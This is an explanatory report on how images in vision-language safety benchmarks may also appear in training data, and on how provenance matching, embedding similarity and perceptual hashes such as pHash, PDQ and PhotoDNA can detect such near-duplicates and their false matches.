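# Detecting near-duplicate images shared by multimodal training data and safety evaluations

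## What it means for a safety test to share images with training data

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes in images and text and answers in text. Developers test the safety of such models by giving them images paired with requests and counting how often they comply with requests they should decline. Many of the images come from the web or from older public datasets. Training data come from the same sources, so a safety test can include images the model was trained on.

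Contamination occurs when training data contains test items, or copies close enough to affect the test score. People use a safety score to predict how a model will treat images it has never seen, but a model that has memorized the test images can score well even if it would handle new ones badly. Most measurements of contamination so far concern capability benchmarks, which test skills such as naming the object in a photograph. It is reasonable to infer that shared images affect safety scores in the same way, but there are few direct measurements.

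### Where a vision-language model sees images

Most vision-language models have three parts. The vision encoder turns an image into a series of vectors (lists of numbers). The connector, usually a small neural network, converts those vectors into a form the language model accepts. The language model processes them alongside the words of the request and writes the answer. *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order of training. Developers train the vision encoder on images, fit the connector to an existing language model, tune all the parts together on example instructions and answers (instruction tuning), and finish with reinforcement learning, in which the model earns rewards for good answers.

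In many recent models, the middle of this sequence has grown into a long stage of image-text pretraining. For example, the recipe in *VIVAS* (2026), a study of visual training signals, uses about 1.8 trillion tokens (fragments of text or image) of captioned images, visual tasks and plain text, then 0.6 trillion of instructions about images, and only about 0.2 billion in the final reinforcement learning stage.

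Few developers train a vision encoder from scratch. Shapourian and colleagues took theirs from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, so a search of the data they assembled themselves would miss any test image that appeared only in the encoder's original training data. Some newer models abandon the staged sequence and introduce images early in language model training. Song, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Both Text and Images Leaked!*, point out that whole test items, including their images, can then enter at the first stage, whereas ordinary language pretraining can expose only their text.

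A language model learns to refuse after pretraining, from examples of unsafe requests. Unsafe requests with images are harder to collect, and according to D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, vision-language models typically inherit their refusals from the language model inside them, with little safety training on images. This inheritance is incomplete. In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) gave the same unsafe text questions to the vision-language model LLaVA-v1.5-7B and to Vicuna, the language model it was built from. Vicuna answered 9.5% of them and LLaVA answered 26.5%.

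The usual fix is safety fine-tuning, further training on examples of safe behaviour, often refusals. Zong and colleagues built VLGuard for this purpose, with 2,000 training images and about 3,000 instruction-response pairs. Later safety sets are larger but still tiny compared with pretraining data. A test image included in one of these sets is paired with an example refusal, and probably matters more there than it would among billions of captioned web pictures, although none of these studies tested that.

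### What a safety test contains

A safety test item has an image, a request and a standard for the response. In an invented example, the image shows a school exam paper with the header "Not to be opened before Monday", and the request is "Write out the answers to these questions for me." The model should decline, and perhaps offer to help the student revise the topic. If the header read "Practice paper" instead, the same request would deserve a full answer, so a model that ignores the image must get one of the two wrong. *ContraSafe-VL* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a safety training set, contains 10,115 such pairs, each with a single request and two images that call for opposite treatment.

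Some test items call for a response other than refusal. In an example from *Guarding with Judgment* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a user asks where the elevator is and the image shows a fire. The right response is to warn the user and give directions to a safe way out, since a bare refusal wouldn't help them escape.

The most common score is the attack success rate, which is the share of unsafe requests that a model answers instead of refusing, so a lower rate is safer. A model that answers 30 of 200 unsafe requests has a rate of 15%. The rate depends on what counts as an answer. Zong and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the response contained none of the refusal phrases on a fixed list. Wu and colleagues had a second AI model judge each response and reported the proportion of harmless ones as a "safety score", so a higher score is better.

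A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless, so test designers also measure over-refusal. *OR-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for over-refusal, defines it as declining to help when a safe and plausible answer is possible, as when a model refuses to answer "What is Harry Potter's criminal history?" *CSR-Bench* (2026) has 296 image-text pairs in which either the image or the text looks sensitive but the request as a whole is harmless. Over-refusal is also relevant to contamination because a model that has learned to refuse a particular photograph will look safer on the unsafe test item that contains it, and may well refuse a harmless question about the same photograph.

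### Describing a shared image

*Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (Ramos, Ramos and Garcia, 2025) sorts cases of shared images along three dimensions: modality, coverage and degree.

Modality describes what accompanied the image in training. In image-only leakage, the training data contains the test image but not its test question and answer. Wu and colleagues report that three test images from SPA-VL, an image-text safety dataset, appeared in their training data, each with different text. In full leakage, the training data contains the image together with its question, label or answer. An example would be a fine-tuning set that pairs the exam-paper photograph with "Write out the answers to these questions for me" and a polite refusal.

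Coverage refers to where the two copies are. Intra-dataset leakage is overlap between the training and test parts of one dataset. Ramos and colleagues found it in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, where some validation images also appear in the training part. Inter-dataset leakage is overlap between a test set and a different dataset. For example, test photographs from OpenImages also appear in LAION, a set of about 400 million captioned images from the web.

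The degree of leakage depends on how alike the two copies are. Leakage is hard if they are identical, as when both datasets include a photograph downloaded from the same page, and soft if they are nearly identical, as when one copy is slightly cropped.

Song and colleagues use a different scheme, based on text. They call contamination unimodal when the text of a test item is in the language model's pretraining data, with or without the answer, and cross-modal when the text and image appear together in the multimodal data. Neither category covers a test image that appears with unrelated text, so Ramos and colleagues' scheme is better for tracing images.

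Safety papers also use the word "leakage" in an unrelated sense. *VLSBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses "visual leakage" for cases where the text of a request reveals the harmful content of its image, so that a model can refuse without using the image. This is a flaw in how the test item is written, and it can occur even with an image that no model was trained on.

### Why matching text or files misses copies

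The standard way to check for contamination in language models is to search the training text for strings from the test. This works poorly for images. A photograph that a safety test pairs with a request may appear in the training data with a news caption, a shop description or a question about its colours, and a search for the request will not find it. Such a search would have missed all three of the SPA-VL images. Text matching also raises false alarms. Joshi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *20/20 Vision Language Models*, note that a stock question such as "What is the title of this chart?" accompanies thousands of unrelated images.

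Comparing file hashes finds only exact copies of a file. A file hash, such as MD5 or SHA-256, is a short fingerprint that a program computes from the file's bytes. Identical files have identical hashes, but changing a single byte produces an entirely different hash. Saving a JPEG photograph again at slightly lower quality changes most of its bytes, so the hashes no longer match even though a person sees no difference. *The 2021 Image Similarity Dataset and Challenge* (Douze, Tolias and colleagues, 2021) treats finding bit-for-bit duplicates as the trivial case of copy detection.

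Comparing the hashes of source files can also miss duplicate images. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026), an audit of datasets of images made from program files, shows two Android apps with different SHA-256 hashes whose images are identical in every pixel. One is in the published training set and the other is in the test set.

Comparing pixels finds only exact matches. He et al. checked their training data against several safety benchmarks for exact text and pixel-identical images. This check takes little compute and is worth doing, but resized or recompressed copies may be present even if it finds no matches. Perceptual hashes, short bit strings computed from what an image looks like, tolerate small changes. In *WasteBench* (2026), a benchmark of litter photographs, re-encoded or resized copies usually keep the same perceptual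 hash even though their files differ.

### Measuring how alike two images are

Heavier edits need a measure with more give in it. A descriptor, also called an embedding, is a vector of numbers that a neural network computes from an image. Networks suited to the task give similar vectors to similar-looking images. The usual comparison is cosine similarity, which measures how closely two descriptors *a* and *b* point in the same direction:

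cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. Real descriptors have hundreds of entries, but the arithmetic is the same with two. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) point the same way, so their similarity is 1, the maximum. The similarity of (3, 4) and (4, 3) is 24/25, or 0.96.

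A detector flags a pair of images as a match when their similarity on this scale is above a threshold. Suppose a test contains the exam-paper photograph and the training data contain ten images. Four are true copies: a recompressed one (similarity 0.99), a resized one (0.98), a cropped one (0.93) and one that fills a corner of a phone screenshot (0.71). A second photograph of the same desk, taken a moment later, scores 0.96. A photograph of a different exam paper scores 0.88. The other four are unrelated and score below 0.6.

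Precision and recall measure how well the detector works. Precision is the share of flagged pairs that are true copies, and recall is the share of true copies that the detector finds.

| Threshold | Images flagged | True copies among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 2 | 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.95 | 3 | 2 | 67% | 50% |
| 0.90 | 4 | 3 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.70 | 6 | 4 | 67% | 100% |

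No threshold classifies every image correctly, because the second photograph of the desk scores higher than two of the real copies. A leakage rate, the share of items that a search finds to be shared, is also hard to interpret without knowing whether the items are training images or test images. In this example, a perfect search would find that 40% of the training images are copies of the only test image, but that 100% of the test set has a copy in training.

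Published thresholds involve the same trade-off. Ramos and colleagues called a pair identical at a similarity of 0.98 or more and nearly identical from 0.95 up to 0.98. They tested these thresholds on 5,000 photographs, some untouched and some edited by rotation, cropping, recolouring and similar changes. At both thresholds the detector recovered every untouched photograph and raised almost no false alarms, but it recovered only 8% of the edited ones at 0.98 and 16% at 0.95. They chose strict thresholds so that a flagged image would almost certainly be shared. Douze and colleagues describe the same preference in commercial systems, where most images have no copy to find and false alarms increase faster than misses as the collection grows.

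### Copies, second photographs and images of the same kind

A near-duplicate, in the sense that matters for contamination, is an image derived from the same original as another and altered by edits such as resizing, cropping, recolouring or added text. Douze and colleagues group image similarity into nested levels, from bit-identical files through nearly exact and edited copies to images of the same object and, most loosely, images of the same category. If someone photographs an exam paper on a desk twice, a moment apart, the second photograph is not a near-duplicate of the first, however high its similarity score, because it has its own original. A photograph of a different exam paper shares only the subject.

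Detectors do not make these distinctions. Many of the soft matches found by Ramos and colleagues show the same person or object in a different pose, so their soft leakage figures include images that nobody copied. The figures also miss many edited copies. *FineVision* (2025) compared the images in its open training set with those in 66 public test sets and flagged the ones above a similarity threshold. The paper did not treat a flag as definitive proof of contamination, and the released data still includes the flagged images.

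Safety training is supposed to include images of the same kind as those in the test. A model that learns from some hateful memes to refuse requests about others has learned what was intended. Zong and colleagues drew VLGuard's training and test images from the same source collections, keeping the collections' existing train and test splits. Second photographs of the same subject are harder to classify because they can contain nearly as much information about a test item as a copy would. A detector tuned to reject them as duplicates will miss this source of leakage.

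Wu and colleagues made their pairs of safety images by having an image-editing model alter a picture until the same request changed from unsafe to safe, or from safe to unsafe. The two pictures may look much alike, but the right response to one is wrong for the other. If one were in the training data and the other in a test, the overlap could lower the safety score as easily as raise it.

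## Tracing where the test images and the training images come from

The easiest step of an audit is to list the sources of the test images and of the training images and look for names on both lists. If the two sets share a source, the auditor compares the images' file names, web addresses, or dataset ID numbers. This comparison is fast because it uses only text, and it can find a copy even if someone has heavily edited the pixels, but it misses copies that have lost these identifiers.

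### What a list of sources can settle

Song and colleagues compared the training sources that developers list for their models with the sources of common benchmarks. The fine-tuning data of the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5, for example, include RefCOCO, VQAv2 and GQA, which pair photographs with phrases or questions. Song and colleagues mark this as a potential overlap with COCO Caption, a captioning benchmark built on COCO, a large set of labelled photographs from Flickr. The overlap is only potential because two datasets can both draw on COCO without sharing any images.

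When two datasets may overlap, an auditor can match identifiers to count the images they share. File names are the least reliable identifiers, since people rename files and unrelated datasets can both contain a "0001.jpg". Web addresses work better for LAION, which supplies links to its images, so an auditor can compare addresses without downloading anything. But one photograph may appear at dozens of addresses, and links stop working. The ID numbers that a dataset assigns to its own images are the most reliable, as long as whoever reused the images kept those numbers.

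The auditor also has to choose what each identifier refers to. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) compares pathology benchmarks with training data by patient case and again by the institution that supplied the tissue. Overlap by institution is higher throughout, and it remains even where removing shared cases appears to have worked. Similarly, an auditor of a safety test can match images by the individual photograph or by the website or meme template it came from. Matching by website or template produces more matches, but each one is weaker evidence of a copy.

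### Tests that reuse older datasets

VLGuard, the safety fine-tuning set from Zong and colleagues, also has a test part of 1,000 images. Both parts draw on the same five datasets:

| Source | Content | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Alert | Flickr users' photographs, labelled private or public | 900 | 400 |
| Hateful Memes | Constructed memes, some with hate speech | 500 | 200 |
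| Harmful Object Dataset | Weapons, alcohol, cigarettes, blood, insulting gestures | 300 | 200 |
| Bad Ads | Clickbait and deceptive advertisements | 200 | 100 |
| Harmful Political Memes | Real memes about politics | 100 | 100 |

The Flickr photographs are the most likely to appear in pretraining data. That would be image-only leakage, because GPT-4V wrote VLGuard's requests and responses later. Full leakage would require the VLGuard test items to enter training, most plausibly through a later fine-tuning set that included them.

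Zong and colleagues describe no deduplication in their account of VLGuard's sources. They kept each source's own training and test splits, so if the same advertisement appears in both splits of Bad Ads, for example, it can appear in both splits of VLGuard.

Hateful Memes needs particular care because it repeats images by design. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (2020) describes how the dataset's builders took memes that annotators had marked as hateful and made "benign confounders" by changing just enough of the picture or text to make each meme harmless. In the paper's example, the words "love the way you smell today" accompany a picture of a skunk. One confounder replaces the skunk with roses, and another keeps the skunk but changes the text to say that skunks have a very particular smell. A model that uses only the words or only the picture will therefore do badly.

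According to *Classification of Multimodal Hate Speech* (2020), each of the two kinds of confounder makes up 20% of the development and test sets. About a fifth of the items therefore reuse another meme's picture with different words. The two memes are near-duplicates with opposite labels, so having one in the training set and the other in the test set could lower a score, as with the edited pairs of Wu and colleagues. Comparing file names won't reveal the link, because each meme has its own file.

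Two of the dataset's splits also overlap. *Hate-CLIPper* (2022) lists 8,500 training memes, two development sets of 500 and 540, and two test sets of 1,000 and 2,000, which add up to 12,540. *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020) gives a total of 12,140 and explains that the second development set reuses memes from the first and adds 140 new ones. The other 400 memes in the second set are therefore reused, which accounts for the difference between the two totals. The second set is called "dev unseen", but about three quarters of its memes also appear in the first, "dev seen". A model tuned on one set and scored on the other is tested mostly on memes already used for tuning.

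This overlap is between development sets, so it doesn't show whether pairs of confounders are split between the training and test sets, which matters for VLGuard.

*HarmTrace* (2026) describes a newer meme dataset, Meme3W, that shows how to prevent the problem. A check of its 10,662 memes found no pixel-identical images across splits. Possible near-duplicates were then identified with perceptual hashes and reviewed by hand, and each confirmed group was put into a single split. Memes that share a template but have different words or pictures were kept as separate items, so the same template can still appear in more than one split.

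### Tests gathered from the web

Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *UnsafeBench* to test image safety classifiers, which label a picture as safe or unsafe. They searched two collections with 158 keywords for unsafe content. After removing duplicates, they had 5,815 images from LAION-5B, a set of 5.85 billion captioned web images, and 7,117 from Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated pictures. They then dropped 2,786 images that annotators could not classify, leaving 10,146, of which 5,060 came from LAION-5B.

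If a model was trained on all of LAION-5B, its training data included about half of the test images, because the test took them from LAION-5B. No search is needed to establish this. Only the images leak, either in pretraining or in the earlier training of the vision encoder. The share may be lower in practice, since many developers filter out unsafe images first. The shared images that remain after filtering would mostly be those labelled safe and the unsafe ones that the filter missed. The labels are less exposed, as Qu and colleagues planned to release the dataset only on request.

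SPA-VL's images also come from LAION-5B. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) searched it with six keywords for each of 53 kinds of harm, skipped dead links, and filtered out very small images, images with more than five words of text, and explicit material. They don't mention deduplication in their account of the collection. The training part has 31,894 images and 93,258 questions, up to three per image. The main safety test, HarmEval, has 265 questions.

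SPA-VL describes its splits by number of questions, so a HarmEval image may also appear in the training split with a different question. An auditor should compare image identifiers across the splits before relying on them. A match would matter more than a match in pretraining data, because the training split pairs each image with a preferred and a rejected response.

UnsafeBench and SPA-VL could also share images, since both teams searched the same collection for similar material. A developer who fine-tunes a model on SPA-VL and tests it on UnsafeBench might then test the model on some of its training images, even though neither dataset appears on both the lists of training and test datasets. Comparing the images' original web addresses would show how many the two datasets share.

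Tracing sources can also reveal that a test and the older classifiers compared on it drew on the same or related image collections. Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) built the dataset for *LlavaGuard* from the Socio-Moral Image Database, a research collection of photographs, and from Google and Bing searches. It has 4,571 training samples, 71 for validation and 824 for testing, and some samples repeat an image under a changed safety policy. UnsafeBench lists the Socio-Moral Image Database as training data for Q16, a widely used safety classifier, so Q16's score on the LlavaGuard test may include images it trained on. Another classifier in that list, NSFW_Detector, trained on part of LAION's 400-million-image collection, and Qu and colleagues tested it on images from the larger LAION-5B.

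### Tests made of generated pictures and text

Some safety tests use images created for the test. For *MM-SafetyBench*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) wrote 1,680 questions with GPT-4 and made three images for each, 5,040 in all. The first comes from the image generator Stable Diffusion, prompted with "A photo of" followed by the question's key phrase. The second shows the phrase in black type on a white background. The third places the first image above the second. A generated picture that leaks into training data therefore affects two test items, because it appears in both the first and third images. Liu and colleagues removed repeated questions but describe no check for repeated images.

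FigStep also turns harmful instructions into pictures of text. *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (2025) reports that FigStep contains 500 images, and Zong and colleagues say its questions cover ten forbidden topics.

Training data collected before these tests existed cannot contain copies of them. Copies can enter later through web crawls that pick up the published files and, more seriously, through safety fine-tuning sets that reuse known attacks, paired with refusals. Typographic images also cause false alarms, because two people who render the same phrase in the same font get nearly identical images without copying.

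A preliminary experiment in MM-SafetyBench used control images that the model had probably seen in training. To show that relevant pictures make attacks more effective, Liu and colleagues put 300 harmful questions to LLaVA-1.5 twice, once with a relevant picture from Google and once with an irrelevant picture drawn at random from LLaVA-150K, a set of instructions made for training the LLaVA models. With the irrelevant pictures, the attack success rate was about 5.1% for illegal activities and 2.3% for hate speech, and it rose sharply with the relevant ones. Relevance may well explain most of the difference, but familiarity could also have contributed, so irrelevant pictures that the model hadn't seen would have made a better control. The benchmark itself uses the generated images and avoids this flaw.

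### A benchmark from the same pipeline as its training set

In *SafeAtlas-VL*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a much larger dataset to train guard models, which judge whether an image, a request or a response is safe. They began with 238.2 million candidate images. Of these, 146.08 million came directly from websites, 38.05 million from search engines and 27.27 million from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Image generators made the other 26.8 million. The final training set has 746,895 different images and about 1.5 million instances, and a separate benchmark has 5,000 instances.

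Their deduplication is the most thorough in this group. They removed exact duplicates, then grouped images whose descriptors had a cosine similarity above 0.95 and kept the best image from each group. They did this before splitting the data, which should keep many near-duplicates from ending up on opposite sides of the split.

Wang and colleagues exclude the benchmark's instances from training, but their description of the split doesn't mention excluding the images too. The same image could therefore appear in both the training data and the benchmark, because the pipeline produces up to four requests per image and four responses per request, or up to 16 combinations. A held-out request might concern an image that the guard model was trained on with a different request and a safety label. Comparing image identifiers between the two parts would show whether they share any images.

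Wang and colleagues also test their models on VLGuard, SPA-VL and LlavaGuard, and say they did not use those benchmarks' training sets. This rules out leakage from those training sets but not from shared web sources. Ramos and colleagues list Common Crawl as the source of LAION's 400-million-image set, and LAION-5B, which supplied SPA-VL's images, was drawn from the same archive. Wang and colleagues adapted SPA-VL's list of harms and, like its builders, used the image-text model CLIP to pick pictures that fit each category. Similar searches of related collections could easily return some of the same images.

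The table below summarizes the likeliest leaks. None of them is a measured rate.

| Test | Source of test images | Likeliest leak | Deduplication described |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLGuard | Five older datasets | Image-only, in pretraining; repeats inherited from source splits, in safety fine-tuning | None; follows source splits |
| UnsafeBench | LAION-5B and Lexica | Image-only, in encoder training or pretraining | Duplicates removed from the collection |
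| SPA-VL | LAION-5B | Image-only, in pretraining; possible reuse with other questions, in safety fine-tuning | None; filters for size, text and explicit content |
| LlavaGuard | Socio-Moral Image Database, Google, Bing | Image-only, in pretraining; image with a safety label, in classifier training | None |
| MM-SafetyBench | Stable Diffusion and rendered text | Full, in later safety fine-tuning | Repeated questions only |
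| FigStep | Rendered text | Full, in later safety fine-tuning | Unclear |
| SafeAtlas-VL benchmark | Websites, search engines, Common Crawl, image generators | Same image with another request or response, in guard-model training | Exact copies, then similarity above 0.95 |

### An identifier check on a hallucination test

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) introduced POPE, which measures object hallucination, a model's tendency to report things that are not in a picture. POPE asks simple questions such as "Is there a dog in the image?" It tests truthfulness more than refusal, and its images have known identifiers.

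*RePOPE* (2025) explains that the most common version of POPE uses 500 COCO images, each with at least three labelled objects. The test has three variants, which share the same images and the same "yes" questions. Each variant has six questions per image, three with the answer "yes" and three with the answer "no", for a total of 9,000 questions. One leaked image therefore affects 18 questions.

*ESC* (2026) identifies the source of POPE's images as COCO val2014, the validation part of the 2014 release. COCO's 2017 release regrouped the same photographs, and Ramos and colleagues note that its training part, train2017, includes val2014, despite the older set's name. Given the rounded sizes of the sets, this must mean most of val2014 rather than all of it. The 2014 release has 82,000 training and 40,000 validation images, and the 2017 release has 118,000 and 5,000. If train2017 keeps all the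 older training images, it has room for about 36,000 from val2014, or roughly nine in ten. A model trained on train2017 has probably seen most of POPE's images.

Comparing file names directly would miss images that appear in both releases, because the 2014 release puts the name of the split in each file name, while the 2017 release uses only the image number. The auditor has to extract the image numbers and compare those.

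An auditor could also look for the same numbers in a model's instruction data. The documented link between POPE and LLaVA-1.5 is that both draw on COCO photographs, which LLaVA-1.5's instruction data include through RefCOCO and VQAv2. The number of POPE's 500 images in that data has yet to be counted. The text paired with a shared image would matter too. RefCOCO describes particular objects in a photograph, so a phrase such as "the dog on the left" gives away the answer to POPE's question about a dog, even though the question itself never appears in training.

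### Direct audits of safety tests

Published checks on safety tests are narrow. Both the exact-match search by He and colleagues and the check in which Wu and colleagues found three SPA-VL test images concern data assembled for safety training, not a pretraining corpus.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, checks CLIP's training data for overlap with 35 datasets, including Hateful Memes. It treats Hateful Memes as free of overlap because the dataset is newer than the training data. This reasoning is convincing for the finished memes but weaker for the pictures inside them. According to *HateProof* (2023), these pictures came from Getty Images, a stock photo agency, and some may have been online for years.

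*CORE* (2026), a study of manipulated news and images, searches more directly for overlap between its training data and four misinformation benchmarks, first by source and then with CLIP descriptors. For each pair of samples, it adds up four similarities: image to image, text to text, and each image to the other sample's text. The researchers inspected the 200 highest-scoring pairs, found only broad resemblances such as two different dogs, and concluded that there was no overlap. However, the combined score is poorly suited to finding copied images with new captions. Such a pair gets the maximum on only the image-to-image term, so pairs with similar subjects and captions can outrank it.

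It is unclear whether anyone has published a search of a web-scale training corpus for each image in a safety benchmark. The accounts of how VLGuard, UnsafeBench, SPA-VL, LlavaGuard, MM-SafetyBench and SafeAtlas-VL were built do not describe one.

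## Perceptual hashes

If copies have lost their file names, addresses and ID numbers, an auditor has to compare the images themselves. With perceptual hashes, this takes little computation, because the auditor compares short strings of bits instead of whole images.

### From an image to a string of bits

Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), from the UK communications regulator, describes the common methods. The simplest is the average hash. To compute it, a program shrinks the image to 8 by 8 pixels, converts it to greyscale and calculates the mean brightness of the 64 pixels. Each pixel then gives one bit, which is 1 if the pixel is brighter than the mean and 0 otherwise.

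The difference hash compares neighbouring pixels. The program shrinks the greyscale image to 9 pixels wide and 8 high, so each row has eight pairs of neighbours. A pair gives a 1 if the left pixel is brighter than the right one and a 0 otherwise, which again makes 64 bits.

To compare two hashes, the auditor counts the positions at which their bits differ, which is called the Hamming distance. The distance between 1101 and 0100 is 2, because the first and last bits differ. The hashes of two copies of an image should have a distance at or near 0, while those of unrelated images differ in about half their bits, or 32 of 64.

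A smaller difference hash is easy to compute by hand. Suppose we shrink an image to three rows of five pixels, with brightness from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Each row gives four bits.

| Row | Pixels | Bits | Pixels after a horizontal flip | Bits after the flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200, 180, 120, 140, 90 | 1101 | 90, 140, 120, 180, 200 | 0100 |
| 2 | 60, 80, 150, 130, 170 | 0010 | 170, 130, 150, 80, 60 | 1011 |
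| 3 | 40, 30, 70, 90, 160 | 1000 | 160, 90, 70, 30, 40 | 1110 |

In the top row, 200 is brighter than 180 and 180 is brighter than 120, so the first two bits are both 1. The third bit is 0 because 120 is darker than 140, and the fourth is 1 because 140 is brighter than 90.

Brightening the image by 30 changes every pixel but none of the comparisons, so the hash stays the same. Brightening it by 80 changes one bit, because the first two pixels of the top row both reach the limit of 255 and the left one is no longer brighter than the right.

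The horizontal flip changes far more bits, 6 of the 12, which is as many as one would expect between two unrelated images, even though a person would recognize the picture at once.

A third method, usually called pHash, uses the discrete cosine transform (DCT). The DCT expresses an image as a weighted sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients to fine texture. For an image of *N* by *N* pixels with brightness *f*(*x*, *y*), the weight of the pattern with *u* half-waves across and *v* half-waves down is, apart from a constant factor,

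*F*(*u*, *v*) = Σₓ Σᵧ *f*(*x*, *y*) · cos(π(2*x* + 1)*u* / 2*N*) · cos(π(2*y* + 1)*v* / 2*N*)

*Data Leakage Detection and De-duplication in Large Scale Geospatial Image Datasets* (Adimoolam, Poullis and Averkiou, 2023) uses a version with *N* = 32. This version keeps the 64 weights for the broadest patterns (*u* and *v* from 0 to 7) and writes a 1 for each weight above their mean. Other versions use the median as the cut-off. The median is steadier, because *F*(0, 0) measures total brightness and is usually so large that it pulls the mean up.

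Adding the same amount to every pixel changes only *F*(0, 0), which stays above the median, so the hash does not change. A horizontal flip reverses the sign of *F*(*u*, *v*) wherever *u* is odd, which changes most of the bits for that half of the weights.

McKeown and Buchanan (2023), in *Hamming distributions of popular perceptual hashing techniques*, measured these effects on 250,000 photographs from Flickr. The median pHash distance between a photograph and its mirror image was exactly half the bits. Resizing and compression had much less effect. The pHash stayed the same for 94% of copies enlarged to 150%, 84% of copies saved at a JPEG quality of 30%, and 39% of 96-pixel thumbnails, though a typical thumbnail was just 2 bits away from its original. An auditor who accepts a small distance will therefore find many copies that a search for identical hashes would miss.

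The same program has to hash both the training images and the evaluation images. Ofcom notes that some versions of pHash smooth the image first and others do not, so hashes from different versions may not be comparable.

### PDQ, PhotoDNA and NeuralHash

Technology companies developed the best-known hashes to find copies of illegal images, above all images of child sexual abuse.

| Hash | Developer | Length | Usual matching distance |
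|---|---|---|---|
| PDQ | Facebook (now Meta), public since 2019 | 256 bits | 31 bits or fewer |
| PhotoDNA | Microsoft and Dartmouth College, 2009 | 144 numbers (1,152 bits) | None published; researchers suggest a Euclidean distance of 150 to 175 |
| NeuralHash | Apple, 2021 | 96 bits | Zero, or close to it |

PDQ is similar to pHash but produces a longer hash. Davis and Rosen (2019), in *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer*, announced its release and acknowledged that it was inspired by pHash, although Facebook wrote PDQ from scratch. PDQ computes a 16 by 16 grid of DCT coefficients and compares each with the median. It also gives every image a quality score, which is low for images with few features. The Go documentation site pkg.go.dev repeats the PDQ specification's advice to treat hashes at a distance of 31 or less as matches and to discard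 any hash with a quality score of 49 or less.

Microsoft has never published the full PhotoDNA algorithm. Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, reconstructed its likely steps from what is known. The program shrinks a greyscale image to 26 by 26 pixels and divides it into 36 overlapping squares. For each square, it adds up the changes in brightness in four directions and records each sum as a number from 0 to 255. Users usually compare two hashes by the Euclidean distance between their 144 numbers. Microsoft licenses PhotoDNA only to eligible organizations, so PDQ is more practical for most auditors.

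NeuralHash uses a set of planes to convert an image's descriptor into bits. Each bit records which side of a plane the descriptor falls on. Apple planned to use NeuralHash to detect known abuse images in iCloud Photos but withdrew the plan after criticism over privacy and security. Accounts of its matching rule differ. The blog Educated Guesswork describes a system that required exact matches, while Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, read Apple's documents as also allowing near matches. Exact matching could miss copies of the same image, because rounding differences between devices can change a few bits of its hash.

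### Matches that arise by chance

A looser distance finds more copies but also more coincidences. If every bit were a coin toss, the probability that two 64-bit hashes differ in at most *t* bits would be

*P*(*t*) = [C(64, 0) + C(64, 1) + … + C(64, *t*)] / 2⁶⁴

where C(64, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* bits differ. For *t* = 4 the numerator is 679,121, and dividing by 2⁶⁴, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, gives 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁴.

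Even a value that small matters because an audit compares so many pairs. Searching for 1,000 test images among 407 million training images, about the size of LAION's smaller collection, means comparing 407 billion pairs.

| Largest distance accepted | Probability for one pair | Expected chance pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.4 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.00000002 |
| 4 | 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.015 |
| 8 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 113 |
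| 10 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | about 4,000 |

At a distance of 10, each test image would have about four chance matches on average, and about 98% would have at least one. An auditor who reported these matches without checking them would report a leakage rate of about 98% for a test that shared no images with the training data.

Longer hashes largely remove this problem. PDQ's limit of 31 differing bits out of 256 is proportionally about the same as 8 out of 64, but the probability that two random 256-bit hashes fall within it is only about 1 in 10³⁷.

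### Why real images do worse than random bits

littlesvr.ca's *perceptual hash comparison phash vs blockhash false positives* (2015) reports a small, informal test showing that the coin-toss model can badly underestimate false matches. The 900 images tested form about 405,000 pairs, so random bits would produce about 0.004 matches at a pHash distance of 10 or less. The test found 63 matches, 31 of which looked false.

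The median cut-off explains a little of the gap because it gives every 64-bit hash exactly 32 ones, which leaves fewer possible hashes and makes every distance even. If all such hashes were equally likely, the expected number of chance pairs in the large search would rise from 0.015 to about 0.055 at a distance of 4, and from about 4,000 to about 9,300 at a distance of 10.

The content of the images matters much more. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel used NeuralHash to hash 30,000 photographs without people and 30,000 celebrity portraits. For the photographs without people, each of the 96 bits was 1 in between 35% and 65% of the hashes. For the portraits, 30 of the bits fell outside that range. The portraits' bits were also correlated, so each additional bit added less information. Faces have similar layouts, which the hash partly records.

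Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel hashed all 202,599 portraits and found 12 cases in which visibly different portraits had identical hashes. The first appeared after about 70,000 portraits, whereas with 96 random bits it would be expected only after about 2⁴⁸ (280 trillion) images. An equally large set of photographs without people produced no such case. They estimate that NeuralHash distinguishes portraits only as well as about 31 independent bits would. At that rate, comparing 1,000 test portraits with 407 million training portraits would give about 230 false matches, even if only identical hashes counted as matches.

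PhotoDNA hashes are much longer but have a similar weakness. At a Euclidean distance of 150, the same portraits produced one false match, and at 175 they produced 32. Pictures of black text on white and memes that share a template, both common in safety tests, probably cause false matches because they also share most of their layout.

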